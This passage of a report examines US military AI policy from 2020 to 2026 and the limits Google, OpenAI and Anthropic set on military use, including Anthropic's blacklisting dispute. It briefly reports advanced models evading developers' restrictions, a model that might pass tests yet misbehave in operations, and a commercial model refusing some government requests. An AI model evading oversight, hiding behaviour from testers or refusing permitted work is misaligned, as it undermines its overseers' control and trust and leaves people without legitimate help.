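Lithuania is a small country that depends on its allies' goodwill, and it left anyway. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the opposite case, a state so powerful that it no longer needs anyone's goodwill. If the United States seemed about to build AI far ahead of everyone else's, its rivals might fear for their survival and attack first. To prevent this, the American government would want to make a credible promise not to use the technology to destroy them.

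The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a state get its way in every sphere and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest stress that AI may never confer one. If it did, the usual penalties for breaking a promise would shrink just as the temptation to break it grew. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments punish one another through later dealings, which a dominant state might not care about, so the penalties abroad "could become negligible".

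In the earlier table, a 0.8 chance of exposure and an audience penalty of 20 gave an expected penalty of 16, which outweighed the gain of 10. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the advantage raises the gain to 100 and cuts the audience penalty to 5. The expected penalty falls to 4, and even perfect monitoring would raise it only to 5, so better inspection would not deter a state from breaking its promise in this case.

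Patell and Guest think some penalty for breaking a promise would remain, because a state might prefer growing rich and admired to ruling as a hated tyrant. They doubt that this would be enough on its own to make a promise credible. Spending money to show goodwill would not help much either, because an aggressive state would spend just as much. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready. They are more hopeful about arrangements such as an escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and lose them if it broke its word, although the assets might have to be enormous.

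Rivals will probably never be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would abuse that advantage. Given this doubt, even partial reassurance might keep them from starting a war. The reassurance would also have to survive changes of leadership, a difficulty that Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A rival may believe that the present government is peaceful and still fear the next one, or fear that this one will change as it gains power. As a partial remedy, they suggest regular diplomacy, which lets other governments keep checking whether American intentions have changed. The Political Declaration's meetings could have served that purpose, at least among the states that endorsed it, but they began only in March 2024 and ended with the change of administration in 2025.

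## The Pentagon's own AI principles, 2020 to 2026

American officials based much of the Political Declaration on rules the Pentagon had already written for itself. In February 2020 Mark Esper, defense secretary in Donald Trump's first term, adopted five ethical principles on the advice of a board of outside experts. The principles covered all the department's AI, in combat and out of it.

- **Responsible:** personnel will use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
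- **Equitable:** the department will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff will understand the technology, and outsiders to a project will be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each system will have explicit uses, and the department will test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
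- **Governable:** systems will be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people will be able to switch off any that misbehave.

A tester can check whether a system has an off switch or a defined use, but not whether an operator's judgment was "appropriate". The military also gave up little by making the promise in 2020, since it already wanted reliable weapons and none of the principles ruled out a weapon that commanders wanted.

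### From principles to procedure

Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under President Biden, issued a memo in May 2021 on putting the principles into practice, naming six areas of work that included governance, purchasing and the workforce. In 2022 the department published the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which assigned tasks in each area to particular offices. The Department of the Air Force summarizes the Pathway's main subjects as governance, workforce development, lifecycle management and collaboration. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the department's AI work, later published a toolkit that project teams could use to assess their systems.

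The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. That December it reported that the department had not defined its AI workforce and so could not fully identify who belonged to it. Without guidance, a contracting officer may never ask a vendor for the design records that the traceability principle requires, and a department that can't identify its AI staff will struggle to show that it has trained them. These audits examined management and did not test individual systems against the five principles.

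The principles had the most force in weapons policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can exercise that judgment by assessing an area and launching a weapon that then picks its own targets.

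The testing rules are more exact. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. If machine learning changes how it operates, the department must test it again. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and three before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

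The 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits. But according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, it required AI in these weapons to be consistent with both the 2020 principles and the implementation pathway. An official reviewing a weapon could now refuse approval because it breached the principles.

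That protection covers only part of the military's use of AI. The directive leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons. Software that plans an operation or recommends a target to a human would normally fall outside it, so only the general principles apply. Outsiders also see very little of the review process. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

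### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, Trump's defense secretary, signed a new AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration now also calls the Department of War (2026). He wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy contains no reference to the 2020 principles or to Directive 3000.09.

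It does have a section on "responsible AI", subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In that section, Hegseth demanded models free of ideological "tuning" that stops them giving objectively truthful answers, and free of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 90 days to write benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days, or until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The section does not mention human judgment, testing, audit trails or the ability to shut a system down.

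The "any lawful use" demand applies only to suppliers. It prevents a company from forbidding uses the law allows, but the Pentagon could still forbid those uses in its own rules. Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office, however, to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) concluded that military AI would now have to meet only the legal standard for force in general. It also noted that Hegseth had not explicitly rescinded the earlier policy on human control, so commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it.

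Duke University's *The law and the U.S.' new declaration on military uses of AI* made a respectable case in 2023 that Washington should follow the law of war strictly but avoid extra restrictions that an AI-equipped enemy would not share. On this view, habits from counterinsurgency could leave commanders needlessly constrained in a much larger war. The argument's weakness is that the law of war has no detailed rules on matters such as retesting updated software or documenting training data. The department's own principles and directives had filled some of those gaps.

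Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements, meaning any rule that Congress has not put into law. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate. In a speech a few days later he said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The 2020 principles, the pathway and Directive 3000.09 are all non-statutory, so on a plain reading the board could waive any of them.

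The under secretary for research and engineering, who runs the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and now has orders to speed things up.

### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, sounds more careful in places. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for this. The memorandum also prohibits using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".

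In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interpreted these passages as part of a move towards a "more cautious, custodial stance". He attributed this move partly to evidence that advanced models were evading their developers' restrictions, and partly to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The privacy group EPIC drew the opposite conclusion in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), writing that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

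EPIC has the stronger argument on surveillance, because a ban on unauthorized or unlawful surveillance forbids only what other rules already forbid. Klare is right that the testing language departs from Hegseth's position in January, when he treated testing as an obstacle. But Trump also ordered agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay", and did not say what should happen if testing causes a delay.

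Much of the memorandum's language on control is about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" appears once, where Trump accuses competitors of having little regard for it.

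Trump also rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024, and its "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes a framework from the same month that prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons.

Finally, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. A regular review makes sense because definitions written in 2012 or 2023 may fit newer systems badly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favored using the update to tighten the definitions. But an annual review also makes safeguards easier to loosen, because officials no longer have to explain why they are reopening the text.

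The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December.

| Document | Position in early December 2026 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles, 2020 | No known rescission; Directive 3000.09 still refers to them | Defense secretary |
| Implementation memo, 2021, and pathway, 2022 | No known rescission; under orders to align with the January strategy | Defense secretary or deputy |
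| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Apparently still in force; replacement overdue | Defense secretary or deputy, with notice to Congress |
| National Security Memorandum 25, 2024 | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 | President |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | In force, subject to the June memorandum | Defense secretary |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | In force | President |
| Duties to report to Congress, 2023 to 2025 | In force | Congress |

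### Dropped, surviving or redefined

The case that Hegseth dropped the principles rests mainly on what he left out and what he chose to measure. Managers of the January strategy's leading projects report each month on how fast they deploy AI, and usage figures help decide which systems keep their funding. The strategy sets no comparable measure for safety. The administration also asked Congress for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that oversees operational testing, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

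For now, though, the principles still appear to apply to autonomous weapons. In March 2026, more than two months after Hegseth's strategy, the Congressional Research Service still described the directive's reference to them as current policy. A program manager who wants to field such a weapon therefore still has a written obligation to follow them, unless someone grants a waiver.

That obligation does not cover most everyday uses. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its staff. It had over 800,000 users within about a month, an official said in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. For systems like this, "kept and redefined" best describes what happened to the principles. The June memorandum keeps reliability under its old name and much of governability as "controllability", the ability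 to monitor a system and correct it. Equity has become a ban on ideological bias. Traceability has largely disappeared, apart from what monitoring and testing require. Commanders remain accountable, but chiefly for respecting civil liberties and avoiding censorship or ideological bias.

By the categories used for other pledges, this change is mostly a revision. It came once keeping the old wording had a downside, because the administration now believed it was in a race and could lose it by following careful procedure. The episode also gives weak support to the idea that governments can bind themselves, since Trump's first administration adopted the principles and his second changed their meaning.

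### Who held the Pentagon to its words

Members of Congress did the most. Senator Gallego of Arizona, a Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the June memorandum and defended Directive 3000.09 as the department's core policy on autonomous weapons (Gallego, 2026). He argued that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might deliberately trigger such incidents to make the United States lose its foreign bases. Among other questions, he asked whether the department had briefed allies on the weapons it was fielding (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He requested answers by 26 June, but no reply from Hegseth seems to have been made public.

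The Senate Armed Services Committee went further on 10 June with a draft of the annual defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, along with the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang reports that the committee tried to make that phrase more specific by requiring that human operators be able to supervise a system and intervene, and that the system record how it selected targets. The department would also keep a register of failures and near misses. Two senior Democrats had proposed most of the language, and the Republican majority accepted it.

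The old pledge clearly mattered here. Senators worried about the new policy could draw on a text the military had worked under for years, so their proposal was hard to call unworkable. They were also not trying to stop autonomous weapons, since the same draft urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version deferred more to the Pentagon, but *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that this version would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets, which the directive does not cover. When Liang wrote that summer, it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

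Officers have made similar arguments with less visible effect, and their views do not depend on the Pentagon's principles. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, responded to the June memorandum by warning that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen", as quoted by PureSource News. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos 2026) draws on a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which Ramos, then leading a Ranger platoon, trusted several reports that all pointed the same way and authorized fire on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have caught the contradictions in those reports but should not make the decision to kill in close ground combat.

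Allies could have objected too, since NATO had adopted similar principles. Defense One reported in January that many European allies were turning away from American technology companies, but attributed this to the administration's aggression towards democracies, not to its AI policy. Anthropic sued to challenge its designation as a supply-chain risk, but did not ask judges to enforce the 2020 principles. NSPM-11 states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

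### Policy and statute

Congress already requires three kinds of reporting by law. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. The secretary must also report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement that the department tell Congress about waivers under the directive.

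All three duties concern disclosure. They make someone in Congress more likely to learn of a weakened safeguard, but they don't require the safeguard itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says that Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability. It adds that Congress could make the directive's requirements law or refuse to fund particular uses.

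The duty to report waivers may also have gaps. The directive lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review. If the Barrier Removal Board exempted a drone instead, government lawyers might argue that the board acted under Hegseth's strategy rather than the directive, and that Congress need not be told. If the rewritten directive dropped the review, there would be no waivers to report, although Hegseth would still have to tell the committees about the change.

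Under the Senate committee's text, a new defense secretary could not end the review by rewriting the directive, because the review would be required by statute. The board could not waive it either, since it can waive only non-statutory requirements. An administration that wanted to end the review would have to either break the law or persuade Congress to repeal the requirement. Congress might still fail to notice a breach or choose to tolerate it.

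On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Congress must authorize a new command like this, but Hegseth can rewrite the rules for its weapons and notify Congress afterwards. The officials in charge planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. If no legislation followed, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

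## Company limits on military use: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

In January 2026, Hegseth demanded that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" terms, which meant giving up their own limits on military use. Three of the largest American AI companies had published such limits at some point. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and withdrew the promise in 2025. OpenAI banned all military use until January 2024. Anthropic allowed most military work but ruled out two uses, and kept refusing them after Hegseth threatened to blacklist it.

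### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied some of the software. Most of its employees found out in early 2018, and about 4,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud division told staff that the company would let the contract lapse the following year.

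Six days later Pichai published AI principles for Google. He listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies meant mainly to injure people, and surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. He also wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The staff had therefore won the argument over Maven before Google made the promise. The promise is most likely to have made a difference that October, when Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may have given up very little by withdrawing.

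Google took on government cloud contracts while the promise stood. In 2021 it and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, and in 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud program worth up to $9 billion. Neither contract clearly broke the promise, because the main purpose of cloud computing is not to injure people, even if a customer uses it that way. Google said Nimbus was not aimed at weapons or intelligence work. But in January 2025 the Washington Post reported that Google employees had helped Israel's military get more access to the company's AI after the war in Gaza began.

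Employees protested against Nimbus as they had against Maven. This time Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins at two of its offices in April 2024. The company had been laying off staff since 2023, and its engineers had less bargaining power than in 2018.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing to lead in AI in an increasingly complex world, and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. If he believed in that ban then, he had since either changed his mind or been overruled.

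The explanation has some basis, since no company in 2018 had a general-purpose model that armed forces badly wanted, and by 2025 several did, in China as well as the United States. But Hassabis and Manyika did not say why competition required Google to drop its ban on weapons rather than narrow it. The timing also fits a commercial motive. Five months after dropping the ban, Google received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in December 2025 Google's Gemini became the first model on the military's GenAI.mil platform.

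In April 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the models should not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto. Several hundred employees had just asked Pichai to refuse classified work.

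Staff kept objecting after Google dropped the promise. About 300 DeepMind employees in London sought to join a union in 2025, partly because of the change, according to the Financial Times. In March 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Google is not known to have lost a contract because of these objections.

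Google was constrained mostly by its staff, and the promise put in writing what they had won. The promise may have restrained the company slightly for a few years. Once the staff lost their leverage and military work became more attractive, Google could remove it with a blog post.

### OpenAI's deleted ban and its contract terms

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. On 10 January the company rewrote the policies, removing the ban on military and warfare uses but keeping a rule against using its services to develop weapons or hurt people. OpenAI described the rewrite as a way to make the rules clearer. After The Intercept reported the removal on 12 January, the company said it was already working with the Pentagon's research agency on cybersecurity tools, and that the blanket ban had left people unsure whether such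 work was allowed.

That was a fair reason to permit cybersecurity work, but OpenAI soon went further. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to work on defenses against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for "warfighting" as well as office work. OpenAI had already removed its old ban by then, so it never had to choose between the ban and a contract of this size.

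On the night Hegseth announced that he was blacklisting Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. These sounded like the same limits that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for defending.

The excerpts OpenAI published from its agreement with the Pentagon allow the department to use the models for all lawful purposes. They forbid it to let the models direct autonomous weapons on their own where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each target. OpenAI's limit on weapons therefore adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules.

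OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so Hegseth could not loosen the limit by rewriting the directive. It also says it keeps control of its safety software, runs the models only in the cloud and has engineers with security clearances involved. Outsiders can't check most of this without the full contract. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a direct competitor, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He wrote it on the night Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business.

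Many users and some of OpenAI's employees were angry. Within days Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI and the Pentagon added language against intentional surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from brokers. This is the clearest sign that an audience influenced OpenAI. But the critics were comparing its contract with what Anthropic had refused to sign, rather than holding the company to its old ban on military use.

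### What Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the best account of the Anthropic dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company passed an 18-month vetting for a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

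Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for commercial customers. The military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Two prohibitions remained throughout, on "mass surveillance of Americans" and on "lethal autonomous warfare". Both were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do or enforce the terms by technical means.

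In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, Amodei argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

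On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

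About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

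### The government's argument

The government had a serious case for refusing Anthropic's terms. Congress and the president decide what the military may do, and voters can remove them, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions to those in law, commanders would have to work out which rules applied to which software. A future supplier might also base its prohibitions on much worse values than Anthropic's.

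According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would require an officer facing an incoming attack to ask a software company for permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

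The department also worried about depending on a supplier that disapproved of its work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, but a planner might reasonably wonder whether the company would object to a future one.

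In its March court filing, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology" or alter it before or during a war. During the litigation, Anthropic showed that it could not reach, change or shut down a model that the military had installed, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

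The worry about future versions is harder to dismiss, because a military that wants up-to-date AI has to keep accepting new models, and Anthropic decides how to train them. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before using it. Testing would probably reveal a model that openly refused military tasks, but it might not reveal one that behaved well in tests and badly in a particular kind of operation. The government had no evidence that Anthropic planned to train such a model.

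These arguments justify buying from another company, which Anthropic never disputed. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could choose not to buy the model. The case for a blacklist is much weaker, and officials' behavior undermined it. Three days before Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply risk, he had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes how, by May, the administration was defending the label in court while trying to work out how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, against cyber threats.

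### Two courts and two statutes

Because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, which had different outcomes.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
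| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Practical effect | Blocks this designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

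Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but found that officials had wanted "to make a public example" of the company. The government then told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

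The appeals court accepted that distinction. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law did not require a bad motive, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but it shaped each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. He also thought Hegseth could cut all ties with Anthropic without first examining every contractor's use of Claude.

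Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress had meant deliberate subversion, so the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading is more natural, because a supplier that states its terms in advance and offers to leave is doing nearly the opposite of sabotage. But the majority's reading is the law unless a higher authority changes it.

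On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. The label remains in force at the Pentagon, but many other federal agencies were still using Claude in September, according to Klare.

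### How narrow the limits were

Some critics think Anthropic refused too little. Its limit on surveillance protects only Americans, so Claude can help watch everyone else. Its limit on weapons applies only when no human makes the decision, so Claude could recommend hundreds of targets in a day as long as a person approved each one, however quickly. Amodei also based the weapons limit partly on what "today's technology" can safely do, so Anthropic could drop it when its models improve.

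This criticism became much sharper after a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. It was the first day of the American and Israeli bombing campaign and the day after Hegseth announced the blacklisting. Iranian officials said that more than 160 people died, most of them children. American newspapers, citing a preliminary military inquiry, reported that US forces had hit the school because of outdated information about the site. They also reported that the military was using Claude, through the contractor Palantir's software, to help identify and rank targets in the campaign.

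Court records show that the Pentagon had Claude in its systems at the time and wanted Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Claims that Claude was used for targeting in Iran, or had any connection to the school, rest on press reports.

Amodei has replied that no red line was crossed. He may well be right, but this supports the critics' argument, because if an officer approved the target, the strike complied with Anthropic's limits whatever Claude had contributed. Anthropic also can't see the military's prompts, so Amodei presumably had to rely on what others told him about how the military had used the model. The limits constrain what Anthropic will agree to in a contract, but they give it no way to find out whether the military has kept to that contract.

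### Why Anthropic held out

Anthropic's leaders took the same position in private that they took in public. Amodei and Michael were exchanging emails about the two limits in December 2025, before the press reported the dispute and before Amodei published a January essay calling for "bright red lines" on such uses. Fear of public embarrassment therefore can't fully explain the refusal. Conviction explains it better, although Amodei was willing to give up other limits. Anthropic dropped most of its military restrictions under pressure, and in the same month as the refusal it loosened its safety policy on dangerous models.

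The contract also mattered. OpenAI's ban and Google's promise were statements on websites, which each company could change alone. Anthropic's two limits were terms the Pentagon's suppliers had accepted, so the department could not remove them without asking. Hegseth's demand forced Anthropic to say yes or no, and the company could no longer revise the limits quietly.

Publishing his refusal constrained Amodei, because reversing it would have humiliated him in front of his staff and customers, but he published it only a day before the deadline. The talks continued afterwards, and nobody outside them knows what the draft of 4 March contained. Anthropic might still have accepted wording closer to OpenAI's.

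Commercial interest is harder to rule out as a motive. Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company, and it might have lost employees and customers by giving in. Its app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, while many people deleted ChatGPT. But Amodei could not have counted on this, and Hegseth had already told him the consequences of refusing. Unless Amodei thought Hegseth was bluffing, profit alone is a poor explanation for the refusal.

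### The price of keeping a promise

Under the rule set out at the start, a firm keeps its pledge when the gain from breaking it is no larger than the expected penalty. A powerful customer can raise that gain by punishing firms that keep their pledges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contract is worth 2 to a company and that breaking its pledge to win the contract carries an expected penalty of 6, so the company keeps its pledge. If the customer then threatens to inflict a loss of 20 unless the company breaks its pledge, the gain from breaking it rises to 22, because the company wins the contract and avoids the loss. That gain exceeds the expected penalty, so the company breaks its pledge.

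The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, far less than Anthropic said it could lose from the sanctions. The company told the court that the full set of sanctions could cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

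Anthropic made the forecast of billions itself and had a reason to make it large. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked most of the sanctions on 26 March, before much of the damage could happen. But the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation and described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

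The consequences were much milder for Google and OpenAI when they revised their limits. Both faced critical news coverage and unhappy employees, and OpenAI lost some users. People who object to a broken promise are scattered and can each do little, whereas the US government is a single customer that can act within an afternoon and has powers no ordinary customer has.

Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A company that wants military contracts now has good reason to promise only that it will follow the law, or to word its limits so loosely that no official could object to them. The dispute has made it riskier to publish exact promises, which are the ones outsiders can check.

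Congress could make refusing the Pentagon's terms less risky for companies without requiring the Pentagon to buy from them. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an observer's account of a July hearing in the California case, reports that the next annual defense bill contained language to stop the government from labeling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. If that language became law and covered both statutes, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms would risk losing the contract but not its business with other military contractors.

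## Pledges made at the White House in 2023 and 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own limits on military use and were accountable for them mainly to staff and customers, but they have also made promises directly to the US government. In July 2023 they and four other companies accepted eight commitments on the safety of their most powerful models. In September 2026 six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Neither document includes a penalty for breaking it. But researchers have scored the companies on the 2023 commitments in detail, which almost nobody has done for other AI pledges.

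### The eight commitments

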